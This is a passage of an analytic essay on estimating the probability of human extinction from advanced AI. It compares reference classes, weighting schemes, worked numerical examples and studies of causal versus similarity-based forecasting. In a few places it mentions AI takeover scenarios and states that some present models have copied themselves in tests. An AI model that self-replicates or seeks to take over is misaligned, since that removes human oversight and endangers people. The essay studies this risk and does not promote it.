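Steinhardt started from the idea that successful forecasters usually average over many reference classes, giving more weight to those that match the question better. He mostly wanted to argue against extreme weights. He thought many people rely on current systems five times as much as on thought experiments, or the reverse, and he found neither defensible. He preferred to give current systems twice as much weight as thought experiments, but said the opposite ratio was also defensible.

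He gave broad classes much more weight than single examples such as humans. He ranked non-human animals last even though they are a broad class, partly because they are hard to study and partly because he expected future systems to be more capable than people. In contrast, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to a class made up entirely of animals, including humans. They can both be right, because the dodo is weak evidence of how a language model will behave but better evidence of what happens to a species when a more capable one arrives.

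Steinhardt thought his largest disagreement with other people was over complex systems. *A neural network undergoing gradient-based training* quotes him as saying that these include brains, organisations, economies and ecosystems, and that they have received little attention relative to their relevance to machine learning. Corporations, the economy and biological systems therefore appear twice in his list, under their own names and as complex systems, so Freitas-Groff's rule for redundant measures would reduce their weight.

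One reader objected that it is hard to give weights without a specific question, because future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. This repeats Goodman's point about similarity. Steinhardt had already said that the right weights depend on the question. Even so, a list like his can reveal large disagreements that would otherwise go unstated.

Steinhardt was asking how future systems would behave. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), for example, he uses a thought experiment to predict what such systems might do and how they might go wrong. Not all his weights can be applied to extinction, because thought experiments have no base rate and nobody has calculated one for complex systems. Using only the weights that match Freitas-Groff's classes (4 for present AI systems and 0.4 for humans and other animals together) gives an estimate of 0.7%. Steinhardt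 never made that calculation and probably wouldn't endorse it.

### Weighting forecasters instead of classes

More recently, the blogger Liam Robins weighted his own reasoning against other people's forecasts in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He considered 11 claims, any of which might save humanity if true. For example, he gave a 15% chance that AI able to outperform people at all significant mental tasks will not exist by 2040, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to conquer the universe. Together, his answers implied about a 37.5% chance of doom.

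He thought that figure was far too high and cut it to about 3%. His reasons were that earlier prophecies of the end of the world had all failed, that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) thought the risk was much lower, and that the AI developers and government officials with the most information did not seem alarmed.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he called most of this adjustment a mistake. He dropped the argument from officials and developers, many of whom had since raised the alarm. He decided that failed prophecies were the wrong reference class, because cranks and religious zealots had made most of them. He now preferred cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only past case he could find was nuclear weapons.

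In this class, an expert's warning is a sign that the danger may be real, not a cause of catastrophe. It is surely a better sign than a preacher's warning. But one past case is too few to give a useful rate, so the change mostly removed a reason for discounting the risk.

Robins did keep some weight on the superforecasters. Their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, and his own probability of doom had risen to 42.22%. He gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

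0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He says, correctly, that most of the increase came from the weights. He now puts the previous year's final figure at 3.38%. If he had kept the same overall discount, the new evidence about AI would have raised it only to 3.8%. Applying the new weights to the old 37.5% would have given 15.5%.

He admits that the 60% weight on the superforecasters is largely arbitrary. The 80% he says he gave them a year earlier would produce 9.1%. Keeping the 60% but taking the geometric mean of the odds would produce 4.9%. His own estimate contributes almost 17 of the 17.42 percentage points, for the same reason that one high reference class can dominate an arithmetic mean.

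He trusts superforecasters less partly because they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. This is good evidence that they underestimate the pace of AI progress, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because someone could underestimate that pace and still be right that people will keep AI under control.

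### A worked example

None of these people weighted classes by an explicit list of causal features. The example below does so for extinction within fifty years, using Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means for four classes and leaving out product defects. It illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

Each class gets a yes or a no for goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity, and advanced AI gets a yes for all four. A class's similarity to advanced AI is e to the minus the number of mismatches. This simplifies the exponential rule by adding up the differences without taking a square root. Each class's weight is its similarity divided by the sum of all the similarities.

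| Class | Pursues goals | Copies itself | Acts fast | Opaque | Similarity | Class weight | Extinction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.37 | 46% | 6.69% |
| Present AI systems | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 46% | 0.0718% |
| Alleged extinction threats | No | No | Yes | No | 0.05 | 6% | 0.00539% |
| Inventions | No | No | No | No | 0.02 | 2% | 3.94% |

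Equal weights give an estimate of 2.7%, and the feature weights give 3.2%. The difference is small even though the feature weights almost eliminate two of the four classes. Species and present AI systems are equally similar to advanced AI, so they split the weight those two classes lose evenly, and the rate for present AI systems is close to zero.

The estimate changes more when we change the list of features.

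| Features | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All four | 3.2% |
| Without goal pursuit | 2.9% |
| Without self-replication | 1.8% |
| Without speed | 4.7% |
| Without opacity | 2.9% |
| With "designed by people" added | 1.9% |
| With "more capable than what it threatens" added | 4.7% |
| With both added | 3.3% |

Adding "designed by people" as a feature lowers the estimate because present AI systems have it and species don't. Adding the capability advantage raises the estimate if species are the only one of the four classes that has it. Someone could therefore get a lower or higher estimate by choosing which of the two features to include.

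Several of the scores are contestable, and the most doubtful is the "no" for the speed of species. Humans took millennia to wipe out the mammoths, but mammoths bred too slowly to adapt in that time, so humans were fast relative to them. Freitas-Groff also already corrects for speed by converting human history into computation, so giving species less weight for being slow adjusts for the same difference twice. Changing the score to "yes" raises the estimate to 4.7%, much as dropping the feature does.

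The class of alleged threats is scored as if every threat were like an asteroid, which neither pursues goals nor copies itself. But about three quarters of the total risk across the class's sixteen estimates comes from deliberate biological attacks, in which people pursue goals and germs copy themselves. If the class gets a "yes" for both features, its share of the weight rises and the estimate falls to 2.3%. Present AI systems get a "no" for self-replication, although some models have copied themselves in tests. A "yes" would make them a perfect match for advanced AI and lower the estimate to 1.8%.

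Each of these changes moves the estimate by less than a factor of two. Now suppose the weights stay as they are in the first table and only the extinction rate for species changes.

| Rate for species | Where it comes from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest figure in the class | 0.12% |
| 0.11% | Megafauna species lost, averaged over all primates | 0.17% |
| 0.524% | Geometric mean of the class | 0.36% |
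| 6.69% | Arithmetic mean of the class | 3.2% |
| 50% | Megafauna species lost after humans arrived | 23% |
| 67% | Megafauna genera lost after humans arrived | 31% |

The highest estimate is about 250 times the lowest. In this example, the estimate depends far more on the rate the forecaster assigns to species than on how she divides the weight between the classes.

Species supply 96% of the 3.2% estimate, and the feature weights already give them almost half the total weight, so giving them all of it would only raise the estimate to 6.69%. But the rate for species could be ten times as high. Weights matter more for people who think the risk is low, because removing species would reduce the estimate to 0.23%. A critic who thinks the comparison with animals is worthless should therefore argue for excluding it rather than for adjusting the features.

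Depending on how rates are averaged within each class, feature weights can raise the estimate slightly or lower it. With geometric means, inventions have the highest rate, 2.78%, and species have 0.524%. Equal weights then give an estimate of 0.86%, and feature weights give 0.37%.

### Similarity within the class of species

The rate for a class also depends on weights. When Freitas-Groff divides the human figure by 450, he counts every other primate species as a full case in which a clever newcomer exterminated nothing. A mouse lemur then says as much about advanced AI as humans do. If each of the other 449 species counted for only a fraction s of the human case, the rate would be

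50% / (1 + 449s)

This gives 0.11% when s is 1, 5.4% when s is 0.018 (the similarity of inventions to AI in the example above) and 35% when s is 0.001. The other primates can outweigh the human case because there are so many of them, as the younger patients nearly did in the hospital example.

There is a reasonable argument for including some of them. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. If greater intelligence usually fails to produce dominance, the human case may be a fluke. A reader could reply that advanced AI would excel at science and planning, the abilities that separated humans from chimpanzees. On that view, chimpanzees lack the causal feature that matters and should get very little weight.

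The class could also be narrower. Freitas-Groff looked into the other human species and thought that perhaps one out of about 18, the Neanderthals, had gone extinct because of *Homo sapiens*. That is about 6%, close to his arithmetic mean for species, but he considered it too uncertain to use. In the example, it would give an estimate of about 2.7%.

Regional differences in megafauna extinction could help to choose a rate. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% did in Africa and Eurasia. He suggests this as a historical analogy for worries that AI capabilities will jump quickly. One plausible explanation is that animals with a longer history alongside humans had more time to learn or evolve defences, much as birds on islands with native rats coped better when new rats arrived.

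The midpoints of the two ranges are 71% and 18.5%. Using them as the rate for species in the worked example gives estimates of 33% and 8.6%. A forecaster who uses 71% needs some reason to think that advanced AI will arrive too suddenly for people to adapt. One who uses 18.5% still assumes that humans, not apes or island rats, are the right comparison.

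## Does weighting by similarity improve forecasts that can be checked?

The worked example put the risk of extinction at 33% or 8.6%, depending on which losses of large animals the forecaster thinks AI would most resemble. Nobody can check either figure yet. In other fields, outcomes are known within weeks or years, so researchers can find out whether forecasters who compare cases carefully do better than others.

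### How to score a weighting

Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a fair test the forecaster can't use a case's own outcome to predict it, so she leaves out one case at a time and predicts it from the others.

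The invented record of 60 introduced predators from the brown tree snake example shows what such a test can detect. In that record, the birds' past experience of predators affected their losses, but the predator's size did not. The table uses the crudest similarity function, which gives matching cases 1 and all others 0.

| Which cases the forecaster counts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All of them equally | 0.185 |
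| Those with a predator of matching size | 0.187 |
| Those whose birds had matching experience | 0.122 |
| Those that match on both | 0.135 |

Matching on experience cuts the score by about a third. Matching on size does slightly worse than not matching, because it splits the record into smaller groups without making them more relevant. Any test of similarity weighting on real data therefore also tests how well the features were chosen.

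### Experts and their analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) is the closest thing to a test of human similarity judgments. Green and Armstrong asked experts to list as many past situations as they could that resembled a conflict, rate how similar each one was, and match each situation's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the experts, then turned the answers into a forecast.

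Across eight conflicts, experts without any such procedure predicted the decisions correctly 32% of the time. Guessing would have done almost as well, at 28%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release about a companion study by the same researchers. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

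The gain is large, but it comes from only eight conflicts. If every conflict drew the same number of forecasts, a single conflict on which everyone went from wrong to right would raise the average by 12.5 points, most of the 14-point difference. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, since experts with direct experience might have done better under any method. The comparison also tests the procedure as a whole, and listing analogies without rating them might have worked just as well. The result therefore supports systematic comparison more than it supports weighting by similarity.

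### Deals, railways and rents

Business forecasts offer more cases. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. A reference class of analogous deals worked better than a few deals that the decision maker knew well. This supports using many cases, however they are weighted. Film revenues are well suited to testing the weights themselves, because studios have many past releases and soon learn how much a new one earned. Lovallo and colleagues built a model to predict these revenues, which they call similarity-based forecasting.

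According to McKinsey Quarterly, film executives tend to take the inside view, and if they look at other data at all, they often do so after forming an impression. Someone who picks reference classes for AI after settling on a P(doom) makes the same mistake.

Large building projects have the best-known record. Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues collected 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects and reported in 2002 that nine out of ten had cost more than planned, by 28% on average. Planners who use his method raise their estimate by the percentage by which similar projects overran. Collins's *The outside view* also recommends checking project estimates against a reference class. The choice of class matters here too, because rail projects overran by about 45% and roads by about 20%. A railway planner who used the 28% average for all 258 projects would still ask for too little money.

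In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to test whether correcting for planners' optimism makes forecasts more accurate. Reference class forecasting beat two standard project-management methods on both cost and time. The method gives equal weight to every project in the class, so the result shows that past outcomes are useful but not whether weighting them by similarity would improve forecasts further.

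The evidence from forecasting tournaments has a similar gap. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a training module in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. It taught people to look for comparison classes along with several other habits, and Chang and colleagues left the question of which ones helped to later work.

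The best evidence directly comparing similarity weighting with a rival method is about housing. In *Rule-Based and Case-Based Reasoning in Housing Prices*, Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman (2007) fitted two models to one database of rents and another of sale prices. The rule-based model uses general rules, such as a fixed amount for each extra room, while the case-based model uses the prices of similar homes. They expected the case-based model to do relatively better on rents and the rule-based model to do relatively better on sales, and the results matched.

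So similarity weighting can compete with the usual alternative, at least for some prices. But people set rents partly by looking at what similar flats cost, so a formula that does the same ought to fit. That reason does not apply to extinctions, which are not caused by people comparing species.

### Why causal features should win when conditions change

Most of these tests drew the old and new cases from similar conditions. Forecasters who favour causal features expect them to help most when conditions change, because a causal relation should hold through changes that break a mere correlation.

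*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified skin cancer example. A researcher builds a model from one group of patients and uses it on another. She knows two causes of the disease, such as sun exposure, and two symptoms. One symptom looks the same in both groups, and the other looks different in the second group because those patients have a different skin tone.

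In the numerical version, the disease equals the sum of the two causes plus random noise, and each symptom equals the disease plus its own noise. Both causes and one symptom shift by the same amount between the two groups. The table gives this shift in standard deviations of the noise, and its entries are average squared errors in the second group.

| Features in the model | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
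|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the steady symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cause | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The model with both causes never gets worse as the shift grows, because the causes still produce the disease in the same way. But it does badly when the shift is small. The symptoms help predict the part of the disease that the two causes don't explain, so the model with all four features is the best of the four models until the shift reaches about 1.2. It beats the model with only the two causes until about 2.4.

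The last row shows that using a genuine causal feature doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The model there includes only one of the two causes, and its forecasts are the worst in every column and deteriorate fastest, because the other cause has shifted too. Kostin and colleagues point out that a well-known method for discovering causes, which looks for relations that hold across several sets of training data, would pick exactly this model if the training sets differed only in the cause it includes.

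*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives another example in favour of the theory. It compares a non-causal model with one that has causal constraints. The non-causal model had lower error on familiar data but higher error once the correlations among the features changed.

In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma died less often than others in these records because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would rate asthma patients as lower risk, and doctors who followed it would send vulnerable people home. Past inventions may likewise have misleadingly good safety records because people took precautions against the ones that looked dangerous.

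### Sixteen tasks in which causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the theory on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains several groups, called domains, and they trained models on some groups and tested them on another. For example, they trained the income models on other regions of the United States and used them to predict incomes in New England. Building these models involves the same choice as similarity weighting, which is what features to compare people on, although the models are not similarity-weighted averages.

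Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by reading the research on each topic. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. A wider list, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that affect it and are affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat. They put high blood pressure on a third list, for effects of diabetes.

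Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the familiar groups and the new ones, allowing for statistical error. Models with the wider list of causal features beat those with the strict list every time. Models with only causal features did not lose less accuracy when moved to a new group, as the theory predicts they would, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more than models with all the features.

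The model with causal features did better on this measure in one task, predicting deaths in intensive care, but only because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly every patient. Its accuracy therefore had little room to fall.

The most surprising results involve features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure when the outcome is diabetes. Five tasks had such features. On their own, these features predicted hardly better than a constant guess, and in two of the tasks they failed badly in new groups. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new groups in all five tasks.

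One plausible explanation is that non-causal features stand in for unmeasured causes. A survey may not record a person's inherited risk or her diet over thirty years, but both affect whether she has diabetes, and her blood pressure partly reflects them as well as the diabetes itself. Dropping blood pressure because it is not a cause discards both kinds of information.

Strict lists of causal features make the problem worse. Only five of the 7,491 features in the hospital records counted as causal on the strict list: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Those five don't show why the patient is in intensive care. A test of such a short list is limited evidence against using causal features. The wider list is a fairer test. It had 1,445 features in that task and still did no better than the full set in any of the 16 tasks.

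Nastl and Hardt also found little help in methods meant to find or exploit causes automatically. In the eight tasks where they could run them, five special-purpose methods never improved on ordinary models that used the wider list. Algorithms for discovering causes usually found none. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is surely a result.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill obviously affects the answer, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain why leaving it out helped models do better in new schools.

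Causal relations can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. They think their results show that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, not that the theory is wrong. Their own simulations support Kostin and colleagues' conclusion that conditions must change a great deal before causal features predict better.

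### What later work adds

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) had a similar result. It presents a system that uses only direct causes, with a proof that this is the best protection against the worst possible change. But it also reports that a version with all the variables did even better on the actual data. Both can be true because the worst possible change need not be the one that happens.

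In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) created 3,450 artificial datasets, each with 40 to 1,000 features and a causal structure known for certain. They therefore knew each dataset's Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Once a forecaster has these features, the others add no information about the outcome.

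Restricting models to the true boundary typically reduced error by between 2%, for a method that already discards unhelpful features, and 35%, for one that can't. When algorithms had to find the boundary from the data, the advantage mostly disappeared. With 200 features, the lists from the most reliable algorithm improved the simplest type of model 98.9% of the time, but improved TabPFN, a modern neural network for tables, only 37.4% of the time.

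In every comparison that Wan and colleagues reported, leaving out a relevant feature hurt predictions more than including an irrelevant one. Conditions did not change between training and testing in their datasets, so the result applies only to incomplete knowledge. On this evidence, a forecaster who is unsure whether a feature matters should lean towards keeping it.

### How far the results carry over to AI

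In *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato's opponent objects that death is not like sleep. Plato replies that researchers have shown that the outside view predicts better, but the research he has in mind covers things like software projects. A forecaster who cites the results above to support an estimate about AI risks making the same mistake, because AI catastrophe differs from railways and hospital patients in at least three ways.

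The number of cases is the easiest difference to measure. In a simple linear model, fitting p features to n cases raises the expected squared error by

p / (n − p − 1)

as a fraction of the noise. With 1,000 cases, going from 4 features to 10 raises this from 0.4% to 1%, which hardly matters. With 20 cases it raises it from 27% to 111%. Fewer cases therefore favour a short list of features, and the record for AI is nearer to 20 cases than to 1,000. This is a real argument for being selective, though not for any particular selection, and it may explain part of why large sets of features do so well in tests with plenty of data.

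AI forecasters mostly set their weights by judgment. This avoids the drawbacks of fitting the weights, but it makes the forecasts depend on the kind of skill that Green and Armstrong tested. The experts who did best in that test had direct experience of their closest analogy. Nobody alive has direct experience of humans first arriving in Australia, and people with direct experience of present AI systems have never seen one that is more capable than they are at everything.

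The lack of known outcomes is more serious. Kostin and colleagues note that old data alone, however plentiful, cannot show whether a relation will hold in the new setting. A few new cases can often settle the question, and the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors. In the skin cancer example, the errors of the model with all four features and the model with the steady symptom differ by 0.83 at a shift of 3 but by only 0.056 at a shift of 1, so telling the models apart takes about 15 times as many new cases at the smaller shift. For extinction or takeover by advanced AI, there are no new cases, so this kind of test cannot choose between a forecaster who counts goal pursuit and one who counts "designed by people".

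The changes in Nastl and Hardt's tasks were modest, such as a different region, school or ethnic group. The arrival of AI that outperforms people would be a much larger change, and the theory predicts that causal features should do relatively better under larger changes. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore weak evidence against using causal features for AI. Causal features would matter less for a forecast about next year's systems, which will have a lot in common with this year's.

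But the theory supports stable forecasts only if the forecaster includes every relevant cause that might shift and is right that those causes will keep working in the same way. The one-cause model shows how forecasts can fail when a cause is missing. Goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity already seem to be an incomplete list, since they don't distinguish a sheep from a brown tree snake. A forecaster who weights classes by those four alone may be making the same mistake as the researcher who knew about only one cause of skin cancer, and she has no new cases that could reveal it.

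The two lessons are also in tension, because having few cases is a reason to keep the list of features short, while the harm from leaving features out is a reason to make it longer. Treating self-replication, speed and opacity as parts of correctability eases this tension by making room for capability and dependence on humans without lengthening the list.

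## Can past cases settle the weights when the outcome has never happened?

A forecaster with few cases needs a short list of features, preferably chosen by something better than intuition. Gilboa and colleagues propose fitting the feature weights to past cases, a method they call empirical similarity. The method needs past cases of both outcomes, but human extinction has never happened.

### Fitting the weights to past outcomes

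The forecaster starts with a trial set of weights. She uses the similarity-weighted formula to predict each past case from all the others, as with the 60 introduced predators, then squares the errors and adds them up:

SSE(w) = (p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²

Here pᵢ is the prediction for case i, and yᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0 as before. She then tries other weights and keeps the set with the smallest sum.

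Suppose she has records of four predators that people introduced to islands. Two reached islands whose birds had lived with similar predators, and the birds suffered no severe losses. The other two reached islands whose birds had no such experience, and the losses were severe. Each pair included one large predator and one small one.

| Weight on the birds' experience | Weight on the predator's size | Error in each prediction | Sum of squared errors |
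|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.89 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

In the fourth row, for example, the predator met experienced birds. One past case matches it exactly, with a similarity of 1, and had no losses. The two cases with losses each have a similarity of e⁻², or 0.14. The prediction is therefore 0.27/1.27, or 21%, when the right answer was 0. The error keeps shrinking as the weight on experience grows, so the best fit ignores size and counts only cases with matching experience.

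Gilboa and colleagues call the resulting probabilities objective, meaning that most reasonable people would agree on them. The 82-year-old's doctor would no longer have to guess that a younger patient is a tenth as relevant. She would need a statistician to choose the form of the similarity function, but no medical judgment, so an inexperienced doctor could get the same answer as an experienced one. Someone still has to decide which features to record.

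### When every outcome is zero

If none of the four predators had caused severe losses, every outcome would be 0. Whichever case the forecaster left out, any set of weights on the others would correctly predict 0, so all sets of weights would fit perfectly. The same is true of a list of 1,000 inventions, none of which killed everyone.

*Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) offers one possible tie-breaker. It adds a small penalty for every feature with a weight above zero, because collecting and remembering information about a feature takes effort. When all the outcomes are zero, only the penalty distinguishes one set of weights from another, so the best list of features is empty. A forecaster who followed this rule would conclude that goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity all deserve no weight, and her forecast would still be zero.

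A single extinction in the record would hardly help. The formula would predict 0 for that case from all the others, so its error would be 1 under any weights. The forecaster could only reduce the errors in the remaining cases, by choosing weights that make the extinction look as different from them as possible. Putting weight on any peculiarity of that case would do this as well as putting weight on its real cause.

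Features that no past case has pose a similar problem. Nothing on record outperforms people at most intellectual work, so the weight on that feature has no effect when the forecaster predicts past cases from one another. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, treat a feature that never varies as one that people can ignore. But the weight can still affect the forecast for AI. With the square-root distance, a large difference between AI and every past case makes all the distances more alike, which pulls the estimate towards the plain frequency. Fitting the weights to past cases cannot show how strong that pull should be.

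### Adding a prior

Forecasters usually avoid an estimate of zero by starting from a prior. Freitas-Groff used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5) for inventions. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate, and its two numbers act like imaginary cases already on record. Here they are half a case in which the outcome occurred and half a case in which it didn't. After n real cases without the outcome, the average estimate of the rate is

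0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven cases give 6.25% and 81 cases give 0.61%. These are close to Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest figures for inventions.

The table shows what happens with other priors.

| Imaginary cases with and without the outcome | Before any real cases | After 7 | After 81 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% | 0.05% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
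| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% | 0.001% |

If the record contained some catastrophes, the estimates in the three rows would gradually converge as the forecaster added cases. With none, the estimates in the top row stay 50 times those in the bottom row however many cases she adds. If she doubles a long list by counting more finely, she roughly halves every estimate.

A record of zeros can still rule out high rates. Freitas-Groff also calculated the rate r at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions so far, which solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.01. r is 5.5% for the longest list and nearly 49% for the shortest. So if the longest list is a fair one, its typical invention almost certainly did not have a 10% chance of killing everyone. But we can't tell from the list whether the chance was 0.1% or one in a million.

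Even the upper limit is less reliable than it looks, because an extinction would have left nobody to compile the list. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for known extinction threats, though he thinks it affects recent man-made threats less.

A prior also gives similarity a new role. If a past case with similarity s counts as a fraction s of a case, as a historical patient does under the power prior, the estimate becomes

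0.5 / (S + 1)

where S is the sum of the similarities. In the worked example, an invention with none of AI's four features had a similarity of 0.018. If all 81 inventions are like that, S is about 1.5 and the estimate is 20%, compared with 0.61% if each counts as a full case. In the original formula only the ratios between similarities mattered, but now their size matters too, and a record of zeros cannot help to set it.

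This can mislead forecasters who think that AI is unlike anything in the past. The less weight they give to past cases, the closer their forecast gets to the prior's 50%, which isn't based on any evidence about AI. Under the prior that starts at 1%, the same 81 inventions and similarities give 0.4%.

### Few cases and many features

The method can work for outcomes that have sometimes occurred, such as the loss of a bird species. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) asked whether people with the same data would then reach the same weights.

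Past cases would settle the weights if the outcome depended on a fixed set of features and there were enough cases. A nearly best fit would then almost certainly give positive weights to exactly the features that matter. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of boiling water. Anyone can repeat the experiment, and only a few things, such as temperature and pressure, could plausibly make a difference.

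Nobody can run experiments on revolutions, and historians can always suggest another military, economic or social feature. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that when features greatly outnumber cases, several lists of features will probably fit the cases almost equally well. They also show that combining those lists gives a worse score, because each extra feature carries a penalty.

Suppose there are ten past cases, five of them catastrophes, and a forecaster considers 1,000 yes-or-no features that are no better than coin flips. Each feature has a 1 in 512 chance of perfectly separating the catastrophes from the other cases, so about two features will do so by chance. If advanced AI resembles the catastrophes on one of these two features and the safe cases on the other, the first gives a forecast of 100% and the second gives 0%, even though both fit the past cases perfectly.

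This result describes a worst case, because Argenziano and Gilboa assume no underlying relation between the features and the outcome. Similarity weighting is also less prone to spurious fits than some other methods. If there are only two cases, one with the outcome and one without, the formula predicts each from the other and is always wrong, however many features the forecaster tries. A regression with enough features would fit both cases perfectly.

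Even when one list is best, people may not find it. With 50 features there are about a quadrillion possible lists, and Argenziano and Gilboa show that the search belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. Two forecasters could therefore disagree only because they stopped searching at different points.

In their 2018 paper, Argenziano and Gilboa discuss how a single case can change which features count. Revolts against Soviet control failed in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Poland's revolt succeeded in 1989, after the Soviet government had introduced a policy of openness called glasnost. If all three cases count equally, the success rate is one in three. If glasnost is a feature that matters, Poland is the only relevant case and the rate is 100%.

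Counting glasnost improves the fit, reducing the sum of squared errors from 1.5 to 0.25. However, part of the improvement comes from the method's default of assigning 50% to any case that resembles nothing else on record. Anything else that was new in 1989 would have improved the fit just as much. Argenziano and Gilboa's formal results don't cover an outcome that has never happened, because they assume at least three cases of each outcome before the new feature appears. After an AI takeover, unlike after the Polish revolution, people might also not get a second case in which to use what they had learned.

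### Settling disagreements at scale

Hospitals and insurers have a better way to settle such disagreements. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert describe a procedure for reconciling two models that make predictions about the same people.

Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and often disagree by more than 5 percentage points. The hospital splits the patients into those to whom model A gives the higher risk and those to whom model B does. In one of these groups, A predicts 30% on average and B predicts 20%. If 22% of the group returned, A was 8 points too high, and lowering its predictions for them by 8 points makes it more accurate. Whatever the true figure had been, at least one model would have been wrong by 5 points or more. The hospital repeats the procedure until the two models rarely disagree.

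Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 patients are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other for 95% of patients. This number doesn't grow with the number of features, so the hospital can record as many features as it likes. With that many outcomes, people who disagree about similarity can settle the matter by comparing prediction errors.

The procedure corrects averages over groups, so it can't show which class is right for the 82-year-old. Her two models might agree on 4% and both be wrong about her. For extinction by AI, the group on which forecasters disagree contains only one case, so if one forecaster says 1% and another says 30%, there is no known outcome to check their forecasts against. They could try the procedure on frequent events, such as security incidents with current AI systems, but agreeing about those wouldn't require them to agree about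 extinction.

### Limits that more data would not remove

Gilboa and colleagues concede several limits of their method, some of which would remain even with a larger record. One is that the method can't follow trends, because a weighted average always stays within the range of past outcomes. For extinction, every past outcome is zero, so the weighted average is also zero.

The formula cannot forecast beyond the range of past outcomes because it goes directly from past cases to a forecast without forming a rule. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that each case could also support any rule that it nearly fits. If every past case lay close to a line, the line would gain support and the forecaster could extend it beyond those cases. Gilboa and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide which rules to allow, because with enough rules, one will always fit the past perfectly and predict badly.

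Fitting the weights also violates the axiom that Gilboa and colleagues use to justify the formula. They call it the combination axiom, and concatenation is one version of it. Fitting violates the axiom because the similarity function then changes as records accumulate. For example, as a hospital collects more patient records, it has less need of dissimilar cases, so the best weights shift towards similar ones even if nobody learns anything new about medicine.

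Causal links between cases are the most serious limit on what past cases can settle. It is clear what it means to say that a glass would have broken if dropped, because people have dropped many similar glasses and none of them affected the others. It is much harder to judge whether Hitler would have won the war if he had crossed the Channel, because wars differ and influence one another. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can meaningfully define objective probabilities in such situations, which may include advanced AI.

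### Is there any suitable class for extinction by AI?

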